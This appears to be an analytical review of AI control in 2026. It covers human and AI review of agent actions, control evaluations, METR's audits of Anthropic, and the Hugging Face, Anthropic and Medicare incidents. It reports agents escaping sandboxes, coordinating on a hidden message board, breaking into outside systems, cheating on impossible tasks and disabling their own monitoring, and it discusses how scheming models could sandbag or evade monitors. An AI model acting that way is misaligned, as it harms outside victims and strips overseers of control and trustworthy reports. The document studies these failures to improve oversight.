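The screened group's result is discouraging for two-stage review. Seven in ten of its requests were oversteps, a far higher share than any real monitor is likely to achieve, and people still approved nearly half. Removing false alarms saves time, but it doesn't by itself make people more careful with the alarms that remain. However, the oversteps in Yan's study were mostly mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, between 84 and 100 per cent of those asked, depending on the group, let the assistant call the airport to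 confirm a flight. Some later recruits were also assigned only to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomised.

In the earlier example, the two checks send about nine of the ten harmful actions to reviewers. If the reviewers recognised 60 per cent of those, as the people who decided on every action did in Yan's study, the company would stop five or six of the ten. If they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, it would stop about one. A trained security team with 19 alarms to read would probably do much better than either group, but neither study tested such a team.

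### The habits of experienced developers

People with experience and a stake in the outcome supervise agents differently, but they still don't check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used software agents every day. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each, and covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

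Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never sought out its reasoning. They put more effort into reviewing the finished code, which they found tiring because they hadn't written it and had to reread it after every correction.

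Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is unreliable evidence when agents make the same errors.

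The shortcuts are sensible when an agent's mistakes are honest, because plans, tests and summaries expose many of them. They protect much less against a schemer, because the agent often writes the plan and summary itself, and sometimes the tests. Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line in serious projects, and another reviewed agents' code more rigorously than a colleague's when the agents' code had to fit into an existing system.

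Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all 17 had volunteered to talk about their habits. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. The interviews can show that skilled users take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are. Agents in 2025 also took on much shorter jobs than agents in late 2026.

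Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated machine does by itself, the less its operators practise, and the less ready they are for the rare emergency in which they have to step in. A developer who approves an agent's code all day writes less code, understands the project less well and becomes worse at judging the next change.

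They add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could teach agents to write more of these summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

This is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments, many of them on older kinds of automation. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two sources are not independent. The decline within a session is well supported, since Anthropic's testers showed it within hours. The evidence that supervising agents erodes a professional's skill over months or years is weaker. A company can act without waiting for stronger evidence, because many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are cheap: breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval.

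Like Greenblatt, they also recommend planting known errors among the items people review, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. If there is one real attack a year, planting one attack each day would raise the share of alarms caused by real or planted attacks from about one in 3,650 to about one in eleven.

### What close supervision costs

Reviewers who are short of time can approve more changes without comment or let the queue grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found both at a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, and each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI-written changes took 22 per cent longer from start to finish. The share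 of changes the company later reversed did not rise, so approving without comment may have been reasonable as quality control. Deliberate sabotage might not show up in that figure, because the company would not reverse a change it hadn't recognised as harmful.

People who automate most seem to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but below 30 per cent of changes from the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators. That group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who these people are. There was also a smaller gap in review rates between AI-written changes and others, but it disappeared when the study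 weighted the figures by contributor.

Users also avoid the burden by turning off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful user could not have made an informed choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

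Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes a person an hour and an agent does it in a hundred actions. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the approvals take 50 minutes. The company saves ten minutes of labour, and may lose them again if the agent sits idle waiting for approval. If the person instead reads the result once, for 15 minutes, the company saves 45 minutes.

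Gardhouse and colleagues see the same difficulty in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by stopping them safely. They think this assumes that people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that someone can halt or reverse it. Both assumptions may be false for a fast agent whose actions are irreversible. They also find that the Act requires makers to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly require the organisations that use the systems to carry out those measures.

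The argument is strong against having humans approve every action, which Anthropic's experiment suggests would give a company little safety for the money. It is much weaker against selective review. A company whose agents take a million actions can easily spare an hour and a half a day to review 19 alarms, and even the full 84 hours might be worth spending if they avoided a serious chance of losing the model's weights. Delay is harder to fix with money, because an agent whose action needs approval has to wait for it however many reviewers the company employs.

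### Handing the review to AI

People could leave most of this work to AI reviewers, which don't get bored and which a company can run on every action. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes cheaper AI monitors as the way to oversee far more actions than people could check. Anthropic's results support this for obvious dangers, since auto mode caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did and performed as well at the end of a long session as at the start. It also saves labour. Teams that adopted it completed about 25 per cent more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

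Better tools could also direct people's attention to decisions they handle well. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. Some of that difference must come from plans being more open to dispute, but it still suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. A company could have people approve the plan and use a program to check that the agent keeps to it. Developers would then no longer need the first of their shortcuts.

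Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They favour grouping related actions for review and letting programs check whatever doesn't need judgement. They doubt that tools are enough, because a clear explanation helps only a reader who is still paying attention, and a wrong explanation can make that reader more confident. No interface can fix a review job that is too long or that the reviewer lacks the expertise to do.

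For control, the reply also assumes that AI reviewers will do as well against a model that is trying to deceive them. Auto mode's designers tuned it mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, and said in March 2026 that they did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. In a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI deception, auto mode missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after improvements. That is encouraging, but a scheming model would look for the kinds of attack that auto mode still misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

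The AI reviewer also must not deliberately let harmful actions through, which is why Redwood Research would rely on weaker models that the company can trust. A stronger reviewer from the same developer as the agent would be more likely to share the agent's honest mistakes. The company can make shared mistakes less likely by varying what its reviewers see. Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. A monitor that did read the reasoning might catch a plan whose individual actions looked harmless.

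## Whether tests can show that safeguards are good enough

A company has to use tests to estimate how many attacks its monitors and reviewers would miss, because it can't wait for a real attack to find out. Everyone outside the company has to trust the result or find someone who can check it.

### What a control evaluation assumes

Redwood Research thinks control evaluations are about as feasible as testing security against human attackers. But a red team's failure to get past the safeguards is good evidence only if the red team is resourceful enough, the testers know what the model can really do, and the test resembles real use.

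A red team that is worse than the model at finding attacks may miss one that would succeed. If the red team is much better than the model, the test makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, and the company may give up useful work unnecessarily. Underestimating the safeguards is safe, though, and becomes less likely as models improve.

Testers also have to measure the model's abilities correctly, even though a scheming model has a reason to underperform. Redwood wants to know how well the model would do if it were trying. That is easier to measure than the best performance anyone could get from the model after years of extra work, which would matter if someone stole the weights. Testers can sometimes estimate an ability indirectly, from a similar task where it is easier to get the model to do its best.

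Evaluators can also check a model by reading its reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 before its release, in which METR had an AI review the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but an auditor who relies on such answers is partly trusting the company. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

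A test can also stop reflecting real use when the tools, the workload or the model change. Redwood compares keeping tests current to the work of a security team, which repeats its analysis when the company launches a service or trains a new model, or just after some time has passed. It also suggests testing during training, for example each time effective computing power has grown fourfold, with enough safety margin to cover the model until the next test.

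Nobody knows how large that margin should be. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. This is less of a problem for a control evaluation than for an alignment test, because the red team makes the model attack instead of waiting to see whether it will. However, the model could still hold back some of its ability.

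### Why a measured 1 per cent may mean 5 to 20 per cent

If a control evaluation found a less than 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from scheming models, Redwood Research would still put the real chance, given scheming, at "probably more like 5% to 20%".

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer (an invented figure). If a company measured a 1 per cent risk from a schemer, its total risk on paper would be 0.2 per cent. With Redwood's discount, the total would be between 1 and 4 per cent.

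Redwood applies the discount because the evaluation itself may fail. The range is a judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of safeguards that passed a control evaluation and then met a real schemer. Two examples, using invented but not extreme inputs, show how a careful person could arrive at it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the test is badly wrong, and a schemer would then succeed half the time, the real risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6 per cent. If those two chances are instead 30 per cent and 60 per cent, the risk is about 19 per cent.

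By this reasoning, improving the score soon does little to reduce the real risk. If the company cuts its measured risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the real risk in the milder case falls only from 5.9 to 5.1 per cent. If it instead halves the chance that the test is badly wrong, the real risk falls to about 3.5 per cent. A company that already has a low score should therefore spend more on a second red team with different ideas and less on repeating attacks that have already failed.

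### How much risk would be acceptable

Redwood gives 1 per cent as an example of a fairly low total risk. The total would be 1 per cent if a company's model had a 10 per cent chance of scheming and a schemer had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of scheming were 20 per cent, a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be no more than 5 per cent. That is the lowest figure in the range Redwood gives for this chance when a test has measured it at under 1 per cent.

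If the company were certain that its model was scheming, it would need a very good result on a very conservative test. Redwood thinks that will be too hard for transformatively useful AI, although earlier models that already pose some risk might pass. To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, a company has to estimate how likely its model is to scheme, even though control was attractive partly because researchers could work on it without settling that question.

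Anthropic's August report shows how much a company may depend on the estimate. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". If it did occur, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. If "somewhat likely" meant 60 per cent, a figure invented here for illustration, the chance of such misalignment would have to be below 2.5 per cent to keep the total risk under 1 per cent. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the evidence on alignment, the kind Redwood trusts least when a model may be scheming.

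One per cent is also a high risk by ordinary standards. Few people would board an airliner with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. If companies released ten models that each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent. A company could defend a 1 per cent risk only by arguing that the alternative was worse, for instance because a less careful rival would go ahead anyway, and testing its own safeguards can't show whether that is true.

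### The evidence that aviation and security have

Aviation regulators can compare their estimates with experience. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and investigators study the crashes, so flaws that testers missed eventually show up in the accident record. Computer security has similar but messier evidence. Thieves constantly attack cryptocurrency exchanges, and an exchange usually notices a theft. Over the years, people can find out how often systems that passed an audit are later broken into. Replacing Redwood's 5 to 20 per cent with a measured figure would require the same kind of comparison.

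AI control has almost nothing like this. Nobody has identified a set of models that schemed in real use, or counted how often such models got past tested safeguards. A successful attack might also leave no obvious damage, particularly if the model sabotaged research instead of stealing something. Companies replace their models within months, so experience with one model may not carry over to the next.

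A long clean record would help less than it does in aviation, because a scheming model, unlike an aircraft, could save its failures for the moment when they would do the most damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer, and that a schemer would have a 90 per cent chance of behaving perfectly for its first year. After a year without incident, the chance that the model is a schemer has fallen only to about 18 per cent. Even if the company ran millions of sessions in that year, they wouldn't count as millions of separate trials, because if one copy of the model is scheming, the others probably are too.

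If 300 independent attempts at an attack all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But they learn nothing about kinds of attack they haven't thought of, however many times they repeat the test. In security, defenders learn about these from real attackers. A company practising control hopes never to learn that way, so it has to find people outside its own team to look for what the team has missed.

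### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor needs much more access than a customer has. Even a nearly black-box control evaluation requires someone to train the model, so the company has to either let the auditor do this or do it itself. Someone testing a released model from outside can measure some of its abilities, but can't find out how much of the company's internal traffic the monitor covers or whether anyone reads the monitor's alarms at night.

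An auditor can assess more if it has the company's written safety argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Another METR (2026) review, in May, was much less favourable, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks from automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions.

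Auditors can find weak reasoning in a document by reading it alone, but they may not learn what the company left out. In October, three METR staff members assessed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that matters most for control (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

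METR has also red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. Red-teaming is much closer to a control evaluation than reading a report is, because a red team can find weaknesses the company didn't know about.

METR got its deepest access to Anthropic so far while studying a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

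### What METR found, and what it could publish

With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

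METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but concluded that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. The August report had understated the acceleration, and outsiders could not have worked this out from the public version.

The dispute was about the speed of research, but a company could report its safeguards in the same way. It could truthfully say "Our monitor flags 95 per cent of simulated attacks" even if its reviewers dismiss half of the flags, and an auditor who saw only that statement would have no reason to object.

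Readers of METR's own work have a similar problem. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

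This was a step back from METR's pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, where METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions matter more here because METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

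Helping rivals build stronger models sooner would also increase risk. This is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to restrict access to one evaluator that the company has chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### Whether the auditors are independent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

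The writer SE Gyges doubts that this can work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would require METR to withdraw.

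The complaint that evaluators lack authority is stronger than the complaint that they are too close to the companies. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including the May review and the November finding about the threshold. But even honest evaluators may be unable to make a company do anything. An AI company that dislikes their findings can end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for that reason.

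Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

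The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

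The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who reads about the case may decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. A company could make this less likely by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may share with evaluators, and by letting evaluators speak to staff without a manager's approval. If the researchers' account is correct, written rules would help only if someone outside the company could enforce them.

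### What auditors would audit against

Official policy has begun to favour outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and is partnering with UK AISI. A pledge to work with auditors does not settle what test result would be good enough or who would act on a bad one.

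Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature. Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safeguards in enough detail to find out whether they work. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster progress could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

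Control may be the best place to start setting standards of evidence for safety. Redwood Research expected people to agree on standards more easily for control evaluations than for other approaches to safety, because control evaluations test what a model can do rather than what goals it has. If companies published the monitoring figures that GovAI recommends, readers could compare companies.

However, full publication would conflict with control. Redwood lists a model's ignorance of the safeguards as one of the defenders' advantages, and a detailed public account of a company's weak points could end up in the next model's training data. METR described its methods in an appendix to its investigation of the Hugging Face incident but withheld its prompts and code. Companies could similarly publish their results and general methods and give the details only to auditors. The public would then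 have to trust the auditors, so it would matter a great deal who chose them and whether the company could dismiss them.

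## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during training and tests. The incidents show whether the companies had switched their safeguards on, who saw the warnings and how those people responded. They don't provide the record of caught and missed schemers that control evaluations lack, because nobody has shown that any of these agents was scheming.

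### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI uses such tests to find out the most a model can do, so it leaves out the filters that stop customers' models from doing dangerous work. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what an agent's code can reach. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

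Both restrictions failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted each other through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had other safeguards that might have caught the agents, but it did not use them on this test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training. It also had auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead. Measuring a model's full ability is a reason to leave out safeguards that block its actions, but not monitors that only watch.

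Staff had several warnings, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a test whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

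On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, a second alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' access and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, but the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

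The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat had long been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

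OpenAI told people about the intrusion quickly once it knew, but it found out a week after the intrusion had ended, and after the victim had already noticed it.

### Detection and response

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face and 23 days before OpenAI blocked the test. A better monitor would not have shortened either interval, because the people on call already had the alert and had correctly traced its source. If they had understood what they had found, they could have kept all such tests switched off until the agents could no longer reach one another. Stopping only that run might not have prevented the attack, since later runs took part in it.

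Two teams had seen parts of the problem by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the internal team made its observation a month before the June alert. Either observation might have looked like an oddity by itself, but together they showed that agents had been communicating and getting onto the internet for weeks. Nobody with the power to stop the tests seems to have connected the two.

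Stopping the test and the models involved took OpenAI days, even with the whole company working on it. Responders began halting the test on 19 July and blocked it entirely the next day. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. Four days later responders found one more version from the same family still running, with little traffic, which shows that a company has to know everywhere a dangerous model is in use to withdraw it completely.

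OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to alerts. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require evidence that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

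If everything works, about an hour will pass between a severe alarm and a pause. That would have been fast enough for an attack that developed over several days, but it may be too slow for others. Within a few hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages in total.

The rule will also be hard to keep if most alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responders get 100 severe alerts a month, 99 of them false, and can clear 90% of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause about ten harmless runs for every dangerous one. Researchers with deadlines would soon ask for exceptions, and the company would have to refuse them.

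OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the agents' reasoning revealed their misbehaviour, but it may overstate how well the monitor works, because OpenAI improved it during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A page also only warns staff, and those who received one in June let the test continue.

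### Anthropic's four cases and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed its first case on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and had disclosed four by 9 September. In each, a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test broke into a real outside system. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This removed the safeguard, which was the test's separation from the outside world.

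In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Telling a model that nothing it attacks is real removes one reason for it to hold back, which makes it more important to keep the test machines separate from the internet. Checking before each run that the machines couldn't reach the internet would have made the models' recklessness much less dangerous.

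ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let agents get online, and on tasks so hard that the agents turned to cheating. The explanation based on operational mistakes fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, so a correct configuration might not have contained them.

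OpenAI's evidence for the second explanation is strong. The July test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company can remove broken tasks from a test, or reward agents for reporting them, without improving its monitors. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task seems impossible.

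The longest known delay in telling a victim came in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. For at least two months the government didn't know to check what the agent had reached, and it would have lost that time whether OpenAI noticed the breach late or reported it late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

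### Three kinds of failure

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two more cases, both from October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while doing routine work. The table sorts the incidents by what went wrong. The Hugging Face attack appears twice because some safeguards were missing and staff did too little about the warnings from other safeguards. The table omits the Medicare breach because its notable feature is the late notice.

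| What went wrong | Cases | Most obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard absent or misconfigured | OpenAI's July test, run without its reasoning monitors; Anthropic's four tests, connected to the internet by mistake | Run existing safeguards everywhere, and check before each test that they work |
| Safeguard worked but the response was slow | OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face | Give someone the duty and the power to stop a run |
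| Safeguard itself impaired | OpenAI's two October cases | Keep the monitor out of the agents' reach |

Missing and misconfigured safeguards are the most encouraging failures for people who think control can work with known methods, because running an existing monitor on one more kind of test doesn't require a breakthrough. When OpenAI ran its auto-review on records of the attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested.

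OpenAI also reran the cybersecurity test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models get, and the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by more than 99%. But this drop comes mainly from a change in how the models behave, and a scheming model could ignore the instructions. The auto-review result is more relevant to control because the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

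The same cases also support the practical doubters. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and expertise for control than almost anyone, yet the gaps were in tests of dangerous abilities, where a failure could do the most harm. OpenAI had high coverage of its coding agents but none of this test, which is the kind of gap that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warned about. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) report that Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. If models keep surprising their developers, companies will keep discovering too late which safeguards they needed.

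The slow response supports the doubters more clearly. People saw the relevant behaviour, identified it and carried on, so the cause wasn't a monitor that missed the attack or reviewers overwhelmed by false alarms. The doubters predicted something close to this when they asked who would have the authority to stop an expensive run and whether that person would know enough to use it. An optimist can fairly answer that OpenAI rewrote its rules within weeks. The new rules should help with attacks that look like the last one, but it will take a few real emergencies, some at inconvenient times, to find out whether staff follow them.

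An impaired monitor is worrying for both sides because it can disable several other safeguards at once. For example, reviewers can't respond to an alarm they never receive. Ordinary security addresses this by stopping people from changing the equipment that watches them. This is harder when companies use agents to maintain their software, since the monitoring code is software too. Two cases are too few to show how often monitors are impaired, but each is a reason to have a person approve any change an agent makes to a monitor.

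In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. She expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, to look hard for the remaining holes. This is a strong argument against relying on sandboxes, and it also supports training agents not to want to cheat. It is a weaker argument against control as a whole, which includes monitors and quick shutdowns for when a sandbox fails.

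By late October, OpenAI's monitoring was no longer purely black-box. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes that read a model's activations, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and finally human responders. The July attack doesn't show that the probes were necessary, since the older monitors would apparently have caught it. But after going through the year's worst incident, OpenAI chose not to rely on outputs and written reasoning alone.

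### What the record leaves out

Incident counts include only the cases that somebody noticed, and many of those came to light because people had started looking. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that further breaches of containment emerged during OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack. In September, Fortune (2026) reported signs of the agents' activity at more websites, including one at Vanderbilt University. A rising number of known incidents may therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more, that companies are searching harder, or both.

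Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, beginning in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks when outside researchers published their own account. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a poor way to report incidents, even if it may be a reasonable way to choose examples for a scientific paper, because outsiders can't tell whether there was one such case or fifty.

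OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework and six more cases on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI observed the six cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, at least four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the earliest case. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, and the Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these.

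Even the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face attack, has an incomplete record. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They reported that no undisclosed redaction was important to their conclusions. They had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Cotra told Sabin that one of these agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm that.

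They also did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the attack. The dates of the early warnings, which matter most for judging control in daily use, therefore come mainly from OpenAI. It had little reason to invent a warning it had failed to act on, so its admissions are fairly credible. Its claim that today's monitors would have caught the agents deserves more caution. METR wants future independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

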